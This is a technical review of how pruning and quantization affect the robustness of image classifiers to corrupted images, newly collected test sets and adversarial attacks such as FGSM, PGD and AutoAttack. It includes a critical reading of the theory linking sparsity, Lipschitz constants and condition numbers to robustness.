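# Adversarial and distribution-shift robustness of pruned and quantized neural networks

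## How networks are compressed and how robustness is measured

Pruning and quantization make a neural network smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. Pruning deletes some of the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Quantization stores the weights, and often the intermediate values the network computes, with fewer bits. Both usually reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary test data. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The full network classified 76.68% of the test images correctly. Pruning half of its weights lowered accuracy to 75.87%, and quantizing the full network from floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers lowered it to 76.46%.

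Pruned and unpruned networks can have similar accuracy but behave differently. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and looked for images on which the most common prediction of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned networks. With half the weights removed, they found 2,193 such images out of about 50,000, although the drop in accuracy was equivalent to a net loss of only about 400 correct predictions. With 90% of the weights removed, the count rose to 5,136, about a tenth of the test set.

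A compressed network may be used on images that differ from the usual test set: noisy photographs, photographs from a new collection, or images that an attacker has altered. Studies disagree on how much compression affects robustness to such images, and even on whether it helps or hurts. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed the work on attacks and found that pruning weakened networks in some experiments and strengthened them in others. Results for plain quantization were also mixed.

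### Pruning

A pruned network is the original ("dense") network with a mask laid over its weights. Let $\theta$ be the list of all $p$ weights and $m$ a list of $p$ zeros and ones. The pruned network computes with $\theta \odot m$, where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, so every weight under a zero drops out. Sparsity, written $s$, is the share of zeros: a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write the ideal mask as

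$$m^* \in \underset{\|m\|_0 \le k}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta \odot m, x_i, y_i), \qquad k = \lfloor p(1-s) \rfloor,$$

where $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask and the loss $L$ measures how badly the network does on training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Trying all masks is hopeless. A layer of just 100 weights that is to keep 10 of them already allows about 17 trillion.

The most common rule of thumb for choosing which weights to prune is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero on the assumption that they matter least to the loss. For example, pruning the weights 0.9, −0.04, 0.3 and −0.6 to 50% sparsity keeps 0.9 and −0.6.

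Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or filters (a filter is the small block of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image), for instance those whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. Removing filters leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any machine. Unstructured pruning leaves scattered zeros, which bring only a limited speed-up on regular hardware, but it preserves more of the network's accuracy at equal sparsity, as Piras and colleagues note. Two networks at 90% sparsity may therefore have had very different parts removed.

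Two networks with the same overall sparsity may also have lost their weights in different layers. Uniform (or local) pruning applies the same sparsity to every layer, while global pruning ranks all the weights together, so sparsity can vary between layers. Suppose a network has one layer of 1,000 weights and another of 9,000. At 90% sparsity, uniform pruning leaves 100 weights in the small layer and 900 in the large one. Global pruning also leaves 1,000 in total, but might leave 700 in the small layer and 300 in the large one.

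The classical method is to train the dense network, prune it, and then train the remaining weights further. One-shot pruning reaches the target sparsity in a single pruning step. Iterative pruning removes a fraction of the weights, retrains, and repeats. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, about 11% are left after ten rounds. Hooker and colleagues instead raised the sparsity step by step during one training run.

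*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) compares three ways to retrain a pruned network. Fine-tuning continues from the final weights with a small, fixed learning rate (the size of the training steps). Weight rewinding returns the surviving weights to their values from earlier in training and repeats the original schedule from that point. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights and repeats only the schedule, including its large steps. Both kinds of rewinding gave better results than fine-tuning on accuracy and compression. On robustness, Pavlitska and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that skipping retraining weakens a pruned network considerably.

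Rewinding grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin introduced in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They proposed that a dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork which, trained alone from those same weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. To find such a subnetwork, called a "winning ticket", they train the dense network to completion, remove the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and repeat until the network is sparse enough. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives 20% per round as the typical cut.

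Weights have to be ranked after training. When Frankle and Carbin removed the smallest weights of a small digit-recognition network before any training, the result was worse than a ticket found iteratively and then reset to new random values. In large networks, the original method does not reliably find tickets, and the usual remedy is weight rewinding, which resets the remaining weights to their values from early in training. Much of the later literature therefore uses "lottery ticket" for a sparse subnetwork that matches the full network when trained alone from its initial or early weights.

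### Quantization

Uniform quantization rounds every number to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. For weights $w$ and a grid of signed $b$-bit integers centred on zero, the rule is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = \Delta\, q .$$

Memory holds the integer $q$, and the network computes with $\hat{w}$. In a layer whose largest weight has magnitude 1, the 8-bit grid step $\Delta$ is 1/127, so a weight of 0.3 lies 38.1 steps from zero. It rounds to $q = 38$, and the network uses 0.2992. At 4 bits the step is 1/7 and the weight becomes 0.286. At 2 bits the grid contains only −1, 0 and 1, so the weight rounds to 0. The error never exceeds half a step, so each bit removed roughly doubles the maximum error.

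For a network to run entirely on integers, its activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, also need a grid. Their range depends on the input, so engineers either fix it in advance by running sample images through the network or compute it separately for each input. With a fixed range, any activation beyond the end of the grid gets the value at the end, which is called clipping. Activations that are never negative usually get a shifted grid, so that no integers are wasted on negative numbers.

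Post-training quantization applies this rounding to a finished network. Hooker and colleagues tried three forms of it on the ResNet-50, which had 76.68% accuracy before quantization. Storing the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers gave 76.65%. Storing them in an 8-bit format and using dynamic ranges for the activations gave 76.10%. A pure integer version, with ranges taken from a small representative dataset, gave 76.46%.

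Rounding to fewer than 8 bits tends to do more damage, and developers often include the rounding in training ("quantization-aware training"). The network computes its output with rounded values, while the training algorithm keeps and updates a full-precision copy of the weights. Rounding is a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so it blocks the gradients needed for training. The standard solution, the straight-through estimator, rounds values in the forward pass but computes gradients in the backward pass as if no rounding had taken place. The zero slope also hinders attackers who rely on gradients. This can cause gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to the attacker even though inputs that fool it lie close to the original input.

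Binarization, the extreme case of quantization, replaces every weight in a network's hidden layers with its sign, +1 or −1, so each weight takes one bit instead of 32. The activations are often binarized too, which reduces multiplications to comparisons of bits.

### Corrupted images

Robustness to corruption is an average: it is the accuracy to expect when something unremarkable, such as fog or a shaking camera, has spoiled the picture. The usual test comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation images and altered them by program in 15 ways, in four groups:

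- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, since the benchmarks should measure how a network performs on corruptions it has never seen.

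The simplest score is the plain average of the error over all types and severities, and many studies report just this, or the matching accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred to correct for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

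with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, as the yardstick. The mean over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, with a clean error of 23.9%, scores 76.7, but the types differ a good deal: 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted glass.

A network can have a low mCE just because it is accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a *relative* mCE, which subtracts the clean error from each corrupted error in both the numerator and the denominator, to measure how much corruption increases a network's error. By this measure, there was almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. The choice of metric matters for compressed networks because pruning often lowers clean accuracy by a point or two, which can give the pruned network a worse mCE than the dense one even where corruption hurts both equally.

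### Newly collected images

A natural distribution shift comes from collecting new images rather than altering existing ones. The standard example is CIFAR-10.1, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by repeating the steps that had produced the original dataset. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled selection from Tiny Images, 80 million pictures filed under some 75,000 search keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and sampled new pictures in the same proportions, so "stealth bomber" is the most frequent keyword in the airplane class of both sets. One author selected about 9,000 candidates, another filtered them, and about 2,000 images remained after near-duplicates were removed. They ran no classifier on the new images until the collection was complete.

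Even this very mild shift cost the 30 classifiers 4 to 10 points or more. Two widely used designs, VGG and ResNet, went from about 93% to about 85%. A follow-up, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images, on which accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one quite well. For CIFAR-10 it is

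$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{orig}} - 72.7\%.$$

The newest and most heavily tuned networks lost the least accuracy on the new images. If the drop came from overfitting to the old test set through years of tuning, these networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder, and they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

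By this formula, a network with 95% clean accuracy should reach about 87.9% on CIFAR-10.1, and one with 93% should reach about 84.5%. If pruning lowers a network's clean accuracy from 95% to 93%, its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 should therefore fall by about 3.4 points, and only a larger drop would suggest that pruning does extra harm under distribution shift. Such extra harm is hard to detect because CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images, so the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 90% runs from 88.6% to 91.3%.

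### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the network err. A budget $\epsilon$ limits its size under a given norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$, while under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 and $\ell_2$ 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, well over the $\ell_2$ budget, but the $\ell_2$ budget lets an attacker change one value by half its range, far more than 8/255.

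Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly both unmodified and under every perturbation the attack budget permits. An attack tries only some of these perturbations, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make even a fragile network look robust.

The oldest cheap attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their starting point was a linear score $w^\top x$. If an attacker moves every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score changes by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and this sum grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average magnitude 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shift is almost 1, though no value has moved by more than about 3%. Treating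 a deep network as roughly linear around the image $x$ gives the attack

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, in other words the direction of change that raises the loss fastest.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead of a single large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

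$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. For $\ell_\infty$, this means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. The attack starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

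These are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network and its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another network and tries it on the target. The 7-step attack left 64.2% accuracy when it was computed on an independently trained copy of the same network. An attacker who has only the dense version of a pruned network can use it for a transfer attack. The strength of the attack matters particularly in compression studies. Pavlitska and colleagues observe that the two studies in their review that found pruning alone helps robustness did not report results for PGD.

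PGD can also fail. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predictions.

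AutoAttack consists of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size whenever progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

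Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with deterministic defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 networks, and one defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Another network had a clean accuracy of 81.30% and a robust accuracy of 79.67% under the PGD version with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under the full ensemble. A CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues lost three points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack has since become the usual reference. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

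Ordinary training gives almost no protection against attacks of this kind. Mądry and colleagues had a digit classifier with 99.2% clean accuracy that fell to 6.4% under FGSM, at a budget of 0.3. The standard defence is adversarial training, which they wrote as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part looks for the worst perturbation $\delta$ of each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on every batch and updates the weights on the resulting images. With 7 PGD steps, for example, each update takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, which takes much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found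 that at larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM images alone become robust to FGSM but have no robustness to PGD.

Mądry and colleagues also found that adversarial training needs a bigger network than ordinary training does. Some of their small networks could learn the task from clean images but predicted the same class for every input when trained against PGD. A boundary that keeps a whole neighbourhood of each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images, so it takes more capacity to represent. One would therefore expect pruning to reduce robustness before it reduces clean accuracy, at least in networks that were no larger than they needed to be.

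## What theory says about sparsity and sensitivity to input changes

The capacity argument of Mądry and colleagues suggests that pruning should reduce robustness, but other theory suggests it could help. Each deleted weight removes a route by which a small input change can reach the output, so a sparse network might amplify such changes less. Whether it does depends on which weights are deleted, what happens to the remaining ones, and which norm is used to limit the attacker's changes to the input.

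### Linear classifiers

Take a classifier that outputs the sign of a score $w^\top x$. To change its decision, an attacker has to push the score to zero. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the best attack is the sign step of FGSM. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the best attack moves the input along $w$ itself. The smallest changes that reach the decision boundary are

$$r_\infty(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad r_2(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_2},$$

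where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\|w\|_2$ is their Euclidean length. A larger radius means a more robust decision.

Pruning usually shrinks both the score and the norm, so the radius can rise or fall. Suppose $w$ and $x$ both equal (1, 1, 0.4, 0.4). The score is 2.32, the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms of $w$ are 2.8 and 1.52, and the radii are 0.83 under $\ell_\infty$ and 1.52 under $\ell_2$. Magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity leaves $w$ = (1, 1, 0, 0), with a score of 2 and norms of 2 and 1.41. The $\ell_\infty$ radius rises to 1.00 and the $\ell_2$ radius falls to 1.41.

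Pruning does not always increase the $\ell_\infty$ radius. When all weights are positive, $r_\infty$ is a weighted average of the input values, and removing a weight raises it only if the corresponding input value is below the average. In the example, 0.4 is below the average of 0.83. If the input were (0.4, 0.4, 1, 1) instead, the same pruning would lower the $\ell_\infty$ radius from 0.57 to 0.40. Under $\ell_2$, the best weight vector for a given input is parallel to that input, so it has zeros only where the input does.

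Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, extended this reasoning from one image to a whole dataset. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes two equally common classes and a linear classifier with the same accuracy $t$ on both. Let $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ be the average correctly classified image of each class. Let $R_2$ be the average $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary, counting misclassified images as zero, and let $R_\infty$ be the accuracy under FGSM with budget $\epsilon$. Then

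$$R_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad R_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})}{\epsilon\,\|w\|_1}.$$

For a given $t$ and given class averages, $R_2$ is largest when $w$ points along the difference between the two averages, which is usually dense. Guo and colleagues conclude that sparsity probably does not help under $\ell_2$, but that under $\ell_\infty$ a highly sparse $w$ implies relatively robust classification, because the $\ell_1$ norm is in the denominator.

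The $\ell_\infty$ half of the theorem is weak, however. It relies on Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a threshold, so it gives an upper bound on accuracy under attack but no lower bound. The upper bound is also often too high to be useful. With class averages of plus and minus (1, 1, 0.4, 0.4) and an attack budget of 0.1, it is 8.3$t$ for the dense weights and 10$t$ for the pruned ones, although accuracy cannot exceed 1. The per-image formula for $r_\infty$ supports the claim better. Theorem 3.2 gives similar upper bounds for more than two classes, with each class's weights measured relative to the average over classes. Experiments by Guo and colleagues on linear digit classifiers showed the predicted difference between the two norms.

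### ReLU networks and the Lipschitz constant

A deep network has no single weight vector, so theorists use its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify an input change. (The same quantity matters for quantized networks, where rounding errors can grow from layer to layer.) Let $g_k(x)$ be the network's score for class $k$, let $\hat y$ be the predicted class, and let $L^k$ be the Lipschitz constant of the lead $g_{\hat y} - g_k$ in a neighbourhood of $x$. Guo and colleagues start from a known guarantee: inside that neighbourhood, no perturbation smaller than

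$$\gamma = \min_{k \ne \hat y} \frac{g_{\hat y}(x) - g_k(x)}{L^k}$$

can change the prediction. If the predicted class leads by 3 and the lead can change by at most 2 per unit of perturbation, the prediction is safe up to a radius of 1.5. For a linear classifier, this formula gives the exact radii above. For a deep network it gives only a safe distance, and the nearest adversarial example may be much further away.

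Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is intractable even for very simple networks, so researchers usually bound it layer by layer. A ReLU unit leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it never magnifies a change. The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is therefore at most the product of its layers' norms.

Theorem 3.3 of Guo and colleagues adds sparsity to this bound. It assumes that a random mask deletes each weight of layer $j$ independently with probability $s_j$, in all layers but the last. Then the expected constant satisfies

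$$\mathbb{E}[L^k] \le c\,\big(1 - \eta(s_1, \dots, s_{d-1}; x)\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of layers, $c$ is a product of weight norms, and $\eta$ increases with the sparsity of every layer. Guo and colleagues infer that an "appropriately higher" sparsity makes an over-parameterized network more robust under both norms.

The proof supports this inference much less than the formula appears to. The constant $c$ uses the weights before masking, so sparsity can lower the bound only through $\eta$. In the proof sketch, $\eta$ comes from the probability that every neuron in the last hidden layer outputs zero. The sketch treats a neuron's output as zero when each of its incoming connections is either masked or comes from another such neuron.

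This chance is negligible in a network of any useful size. One of the digit classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, with 30,000 connections between them. Suppose a mask removes each of these connections with probability 0.9 and the first layer stays dense. The chance that all 30,000 disappear is $0.9^{30000}$, or about $10^{-1373}$. At 99% sparsity it is about $10^{-131}$. If they did all disappear, the network would resist attack only because it would give every image the same scores.

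Random masks do reduce sensitivity by shrinking the weights. On average they keep a share $1-s$ of the squared weights, so the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) falls to at most about $\sqrt{1-s}$ of its old value, or 32% at 90% sparsity. At that sparsity, the bound on the Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of about three for each masked layer. But the guarantee $\gamma$ is a ratio, and masking also reduces the lead in the numerator. In a linear classifier, a random mask at 90% sparsity leaves on average 10% of the score, 10% of $\|w\|_1$ and about 32% of $\|w\|_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ radius therefore stays about the same and the $\ell_2$ radius drops to roughly a third, although the Lipschitz constant falls under both norms.

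The theorem also differs from practice, where pruning removes the smallest weights instead of random ones. Retraining then changes the remaining weights and can make them larger. The theorem gives only an upper bound on sensitivity, so a smaller bound does not prove that a particular network has become less sensitive. Because $\eta$ always increases with sparsity, the theorem predicts steady improvement until no weights are left. But Guo and colleagues themselves found that robustness drops beyond some level of sparsity, and they attribute the drop to lost capacity, which the theorem does not account for.

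### Ill-conditioned weight matrices

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, accept the theorem of Guo and colleagues and propose an explanation for the later drop. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors along different perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest:

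$$\kappa(W) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}(W)}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}.$$

According to Feng and colleagues, moderate sparsity improves robustness by limiting the Lipschitz constant. Extreme sparsity can zero out whole rows or columns of a weight matrix, so that the matrix loses rank, its smallest singular value becomes zero, and its condition number becomes infinite. They argue that beyond this point the condition number dominates and robustness collapses.

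The idea that a high condition number makes a network fragile goes back to Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*. If a layer computes $y = Wx$ and a perturbation $\delta x$ changes the output by $\delta y$, then

$$\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|} \le \kappa(W)\,\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|}.$$

This inequality concerns relative change. Take a layer that multiplies its first input by 1 and its second by 0.01, so that $\kappa$ is 100. For the input (0, 1), the output has length 0.01, and a perturbation of 0.03 to the first input changes the output by 0.03, three times the length of the original output. For the input (1, 0), the same perturbation changes the output by 3%. A high condition number is therefore dangerous if the images lie along directions that the layer shrinks, but it does not make the layer magnify perturbations,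 and the layer in this example magnifies none.

Feng and colleagues connect the two quantities in their Theorem 3.4, which states that $\tfrac{1}{2} L^k / \|W\| \le \kappa(W)$. They argue that sparsity shrinks $\|W\|$ and so forces $\kappa(W)$ up. The inequality doesn't support this argument, because it holds for every matrix, dense or sparse. The proof treats the network as a linear map, whose output changes by at most $\|W\|$ times the input change. This alone gives $L^k \le 2\|W\|$, so the left side is at most 1, and a condition number is always at least 1.

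Losing rank does not necessarily make a network less robust. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero makes its layer's condition number infinite, but it passes on no perturbation. Deleting that neuron can make the condition number finite again without changing any prediction.

The experiments are mixed too. Singh and colleagues added a penalty that pushes weight matrices towards a condition number of 1. In a small convolutional network for digits, it cut the highest condition number of any layer from 17.6 to 3.7 and raised accuracy under FGSM from 79% to 88% at a budget of 0.1. But adversarial training of the same network raised both the condition number, to 121.8, and accuracy at a budget of 0.3, from 2% to 87%. All these accuracies were measured under FGSM, so the 87% may overstate robustness to stronger attacks.

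Feng and colleagues also tested a penalty on adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks for CIFAR-10. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.9% to 54.1% at 90% sparsity, and from 45.6% to 53.5% at 95%. The larger gain at higher sparsity fits their account. However, the penalty is the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm, so halving all of a layer's weights reduces the penalty without changing the condition number. The gains show that controlling the size of the weights helps very sparse networks, but not that the condition number is the reason.

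### Concentrated weights

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, study the kinds of structure that make a network easy to compress. A layer is neuron-compressible if a few rows of its weight matrix, each holding the incoming weights of one neuron, contain most of its total magnitude. It is spectrally compressible if a few singular values dominate, so a low-rank matrix can replace it. In both cases the layer amplifies inputs strongly along a few directions, and an attacker gets the most amplification by aligning a perturbation with one of them.

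Their measure of compressibility keeps the $k$ largest items in a list, here the row sums or the singular values. Let $\tau$ be the share of the total that the other items hold, and let the $k$-th largest item be $1-\beta$ times the largest. Theorem 3.1 states that for a layer with $h$ inputs and $h$ outputs,

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F ,$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, and $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The proof takes three steps:

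1. The $k$ largest singular values add up to $1-\tau$ of the total, and each is at least $(1-\beta)$ times the largest. So $k(1-\beta)\,\sigma_{\max}$ is at most $(1-\tau)$ times the total.
2. The total of $h$ singular values is at most $\sqrt h$ times the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. That square root equals the Frobenius norm, and dividing by $k(1-\beta)$ gives the result.

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the matching quantity is $\|W\|_\infty$, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. With $k$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ now describing the row sums,

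$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_r} + h\tau_r}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

Here $k_r$ and $\tau_r$ describe sparsity within each row, where $k_r$ is the number of largest weights kept and $\tau_r$ is the relative size of the rest. The bound rises with fewer dominant neurons (a smaller $k$) and falls with fewer weights per neuron (a smaller $k_r$).

A 4-by-4 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 2 illustrates the difference. If its four singular values are equal, each is 1. If only two are nonzero and those two are equal, each is about 1.41. If only one is nonzero, it is 2. The table gives both norms for four such matrices.

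| Nonzero weights | Sparsity | Spectral norm ($\ell_2$) | Largest row sum ($\ell_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| four perpendicular rows with entries ±0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| two perpendicular rows with entries ±0.71 | 50% | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| one row with entries ±1 | 75% | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| a single 1 in every row and column | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two matrices have the same sparsity and Frobenius norm, but the one with a full row can magnify an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation four times as much as the one with scattered weights, and an $\ell_2$ perturbation twice as much. The matrix with scattered weights has half the $\ell_\infty$ factor of the dense matrix and the same $\ell_2$ factor.

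An upper bound that rises does not prove that the norm itself rises. For the singular values in the example, the bound gives 1, 2 and 4 where the true spectral norms are 1, 1.41 and 2. Barsbey and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h\tau^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F \le \|W\|_2 ,$$

which gives exactly 1, 1.41 and 2 here. It becomes empty when $\tau$ exceeds $1/\sqrt h$. In a layer of 2,000 neurons, the width of one of their test networks, the smaller singular values must hold less than about 2.2% of the total for the bound to say anything.

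The comparison also depends on a fixed Frobenius norm. Deleting two of four singular values of size 1 leaves the spectral norm at 1 and reduces the Frobenius norm from 2 to 1.41. Pruning alone therefore does not create stronger directions. Stronger directions arise when training concentrates the same amount of weight in fewer neurons or singular values, for example because a penalty encourages this, or when retraining after pruning makes the remaining weights larger. For this reason, Barsbey and colleagues mainly compare networks that differ in compressibility but have not yet been compressed. They acknowledge that actual compression can harm robustness through imbalance among neurons or singular values and help it by reducing the Frobenius norm.

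Theorem 3.2 extends the bounds to a whole network by multiplying the layer bounds together with correction factors for how well the strong directions of one layer line up with those of the next. If they line up perfectly, three layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, can magnify a perturbation eightfold. By Corollary 3.3, an attack with budget $\epsilon$ on a two-class network with logistic loss raises the expected loss by at most $\epsilon$ times the network bound times a norm of the final layer's weights.

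To check the corollary, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 300 neurons to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and varied the rank of the hidden layers. The bound correlated strongly with the measured gap between the loss under attack and the clean loss ($\rho = 0.947$), but it was about ten times too large. It can therefore rank these networks but cannot predict how much an attack will raise the loss. The test was also limited because it varied only the rank, in one small architecture, and any quantity that changes steadily with rank would correlate well with the gap. The correction factors showed no consistent pattern as the rank changed, while the product of the layers' spectral norms rose as predicted.

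The theory also predicts that concentrated weights and larger weights have different effects. A strong direction depends on the weights rather than on any particular image, so compressible networks should be vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many images. Increasing all weights evenly should make a network more sensitive without creating this shared weakness. Experiments by Barsbey and colleagues agree with both predictions.

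### Sparse input projections

Sparsity can also be applied to the preprocessing before a network. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces an image to a few numbers, each a weighted sum of all the pixels. Sparse PCA restricts each sum to a small number of pixels. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, derive certificates for classifiers that take these numbers as input. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a given prediction.

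If the projection matrix is $W$ and a linear classifier with weights $u$ follows it, the combined classifier is linear in the pixels with weight vector $W^\top u$. The certified radii are then the linear ones from the start of this section:

$$\epsilon_\infty(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1}, \qquad \epsilon_2(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_2},$$

where $m(x)$ is the size of the score on a correctly classified image. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparse projections reduce both denominators.

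The argument is sound in outline for $\ell_\infty$. Each row of the projection has Euclidean length 1. If a row uses all 784 pixels of a digit image, its absolute weights can add up to as much as $\sqrt{784} = 28$. If it uses only 5% of the pixels, as in their digit experiments, the sum cannot exceed about 6.2. The argument fails for $\ell_2$. Their bound depends on the spectral norm of $W$, which is exactly 1 for ordinary PCA because its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. The rows of sparse PCA also have length 1, so its spectral norm is at least 1, and sparsity cannot improve the $\ell_2$ bound.

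Steunou and colleagues point out that their certificates assume a given margin $m(x)$, which a sparser projection does not guarantee. They also extend the argument to networks by multiplying the norm of the projection by the Lipschitz constant of the network that follows it. But they train a separate network for each projection, so the networks' Lipschitz constants may differ.

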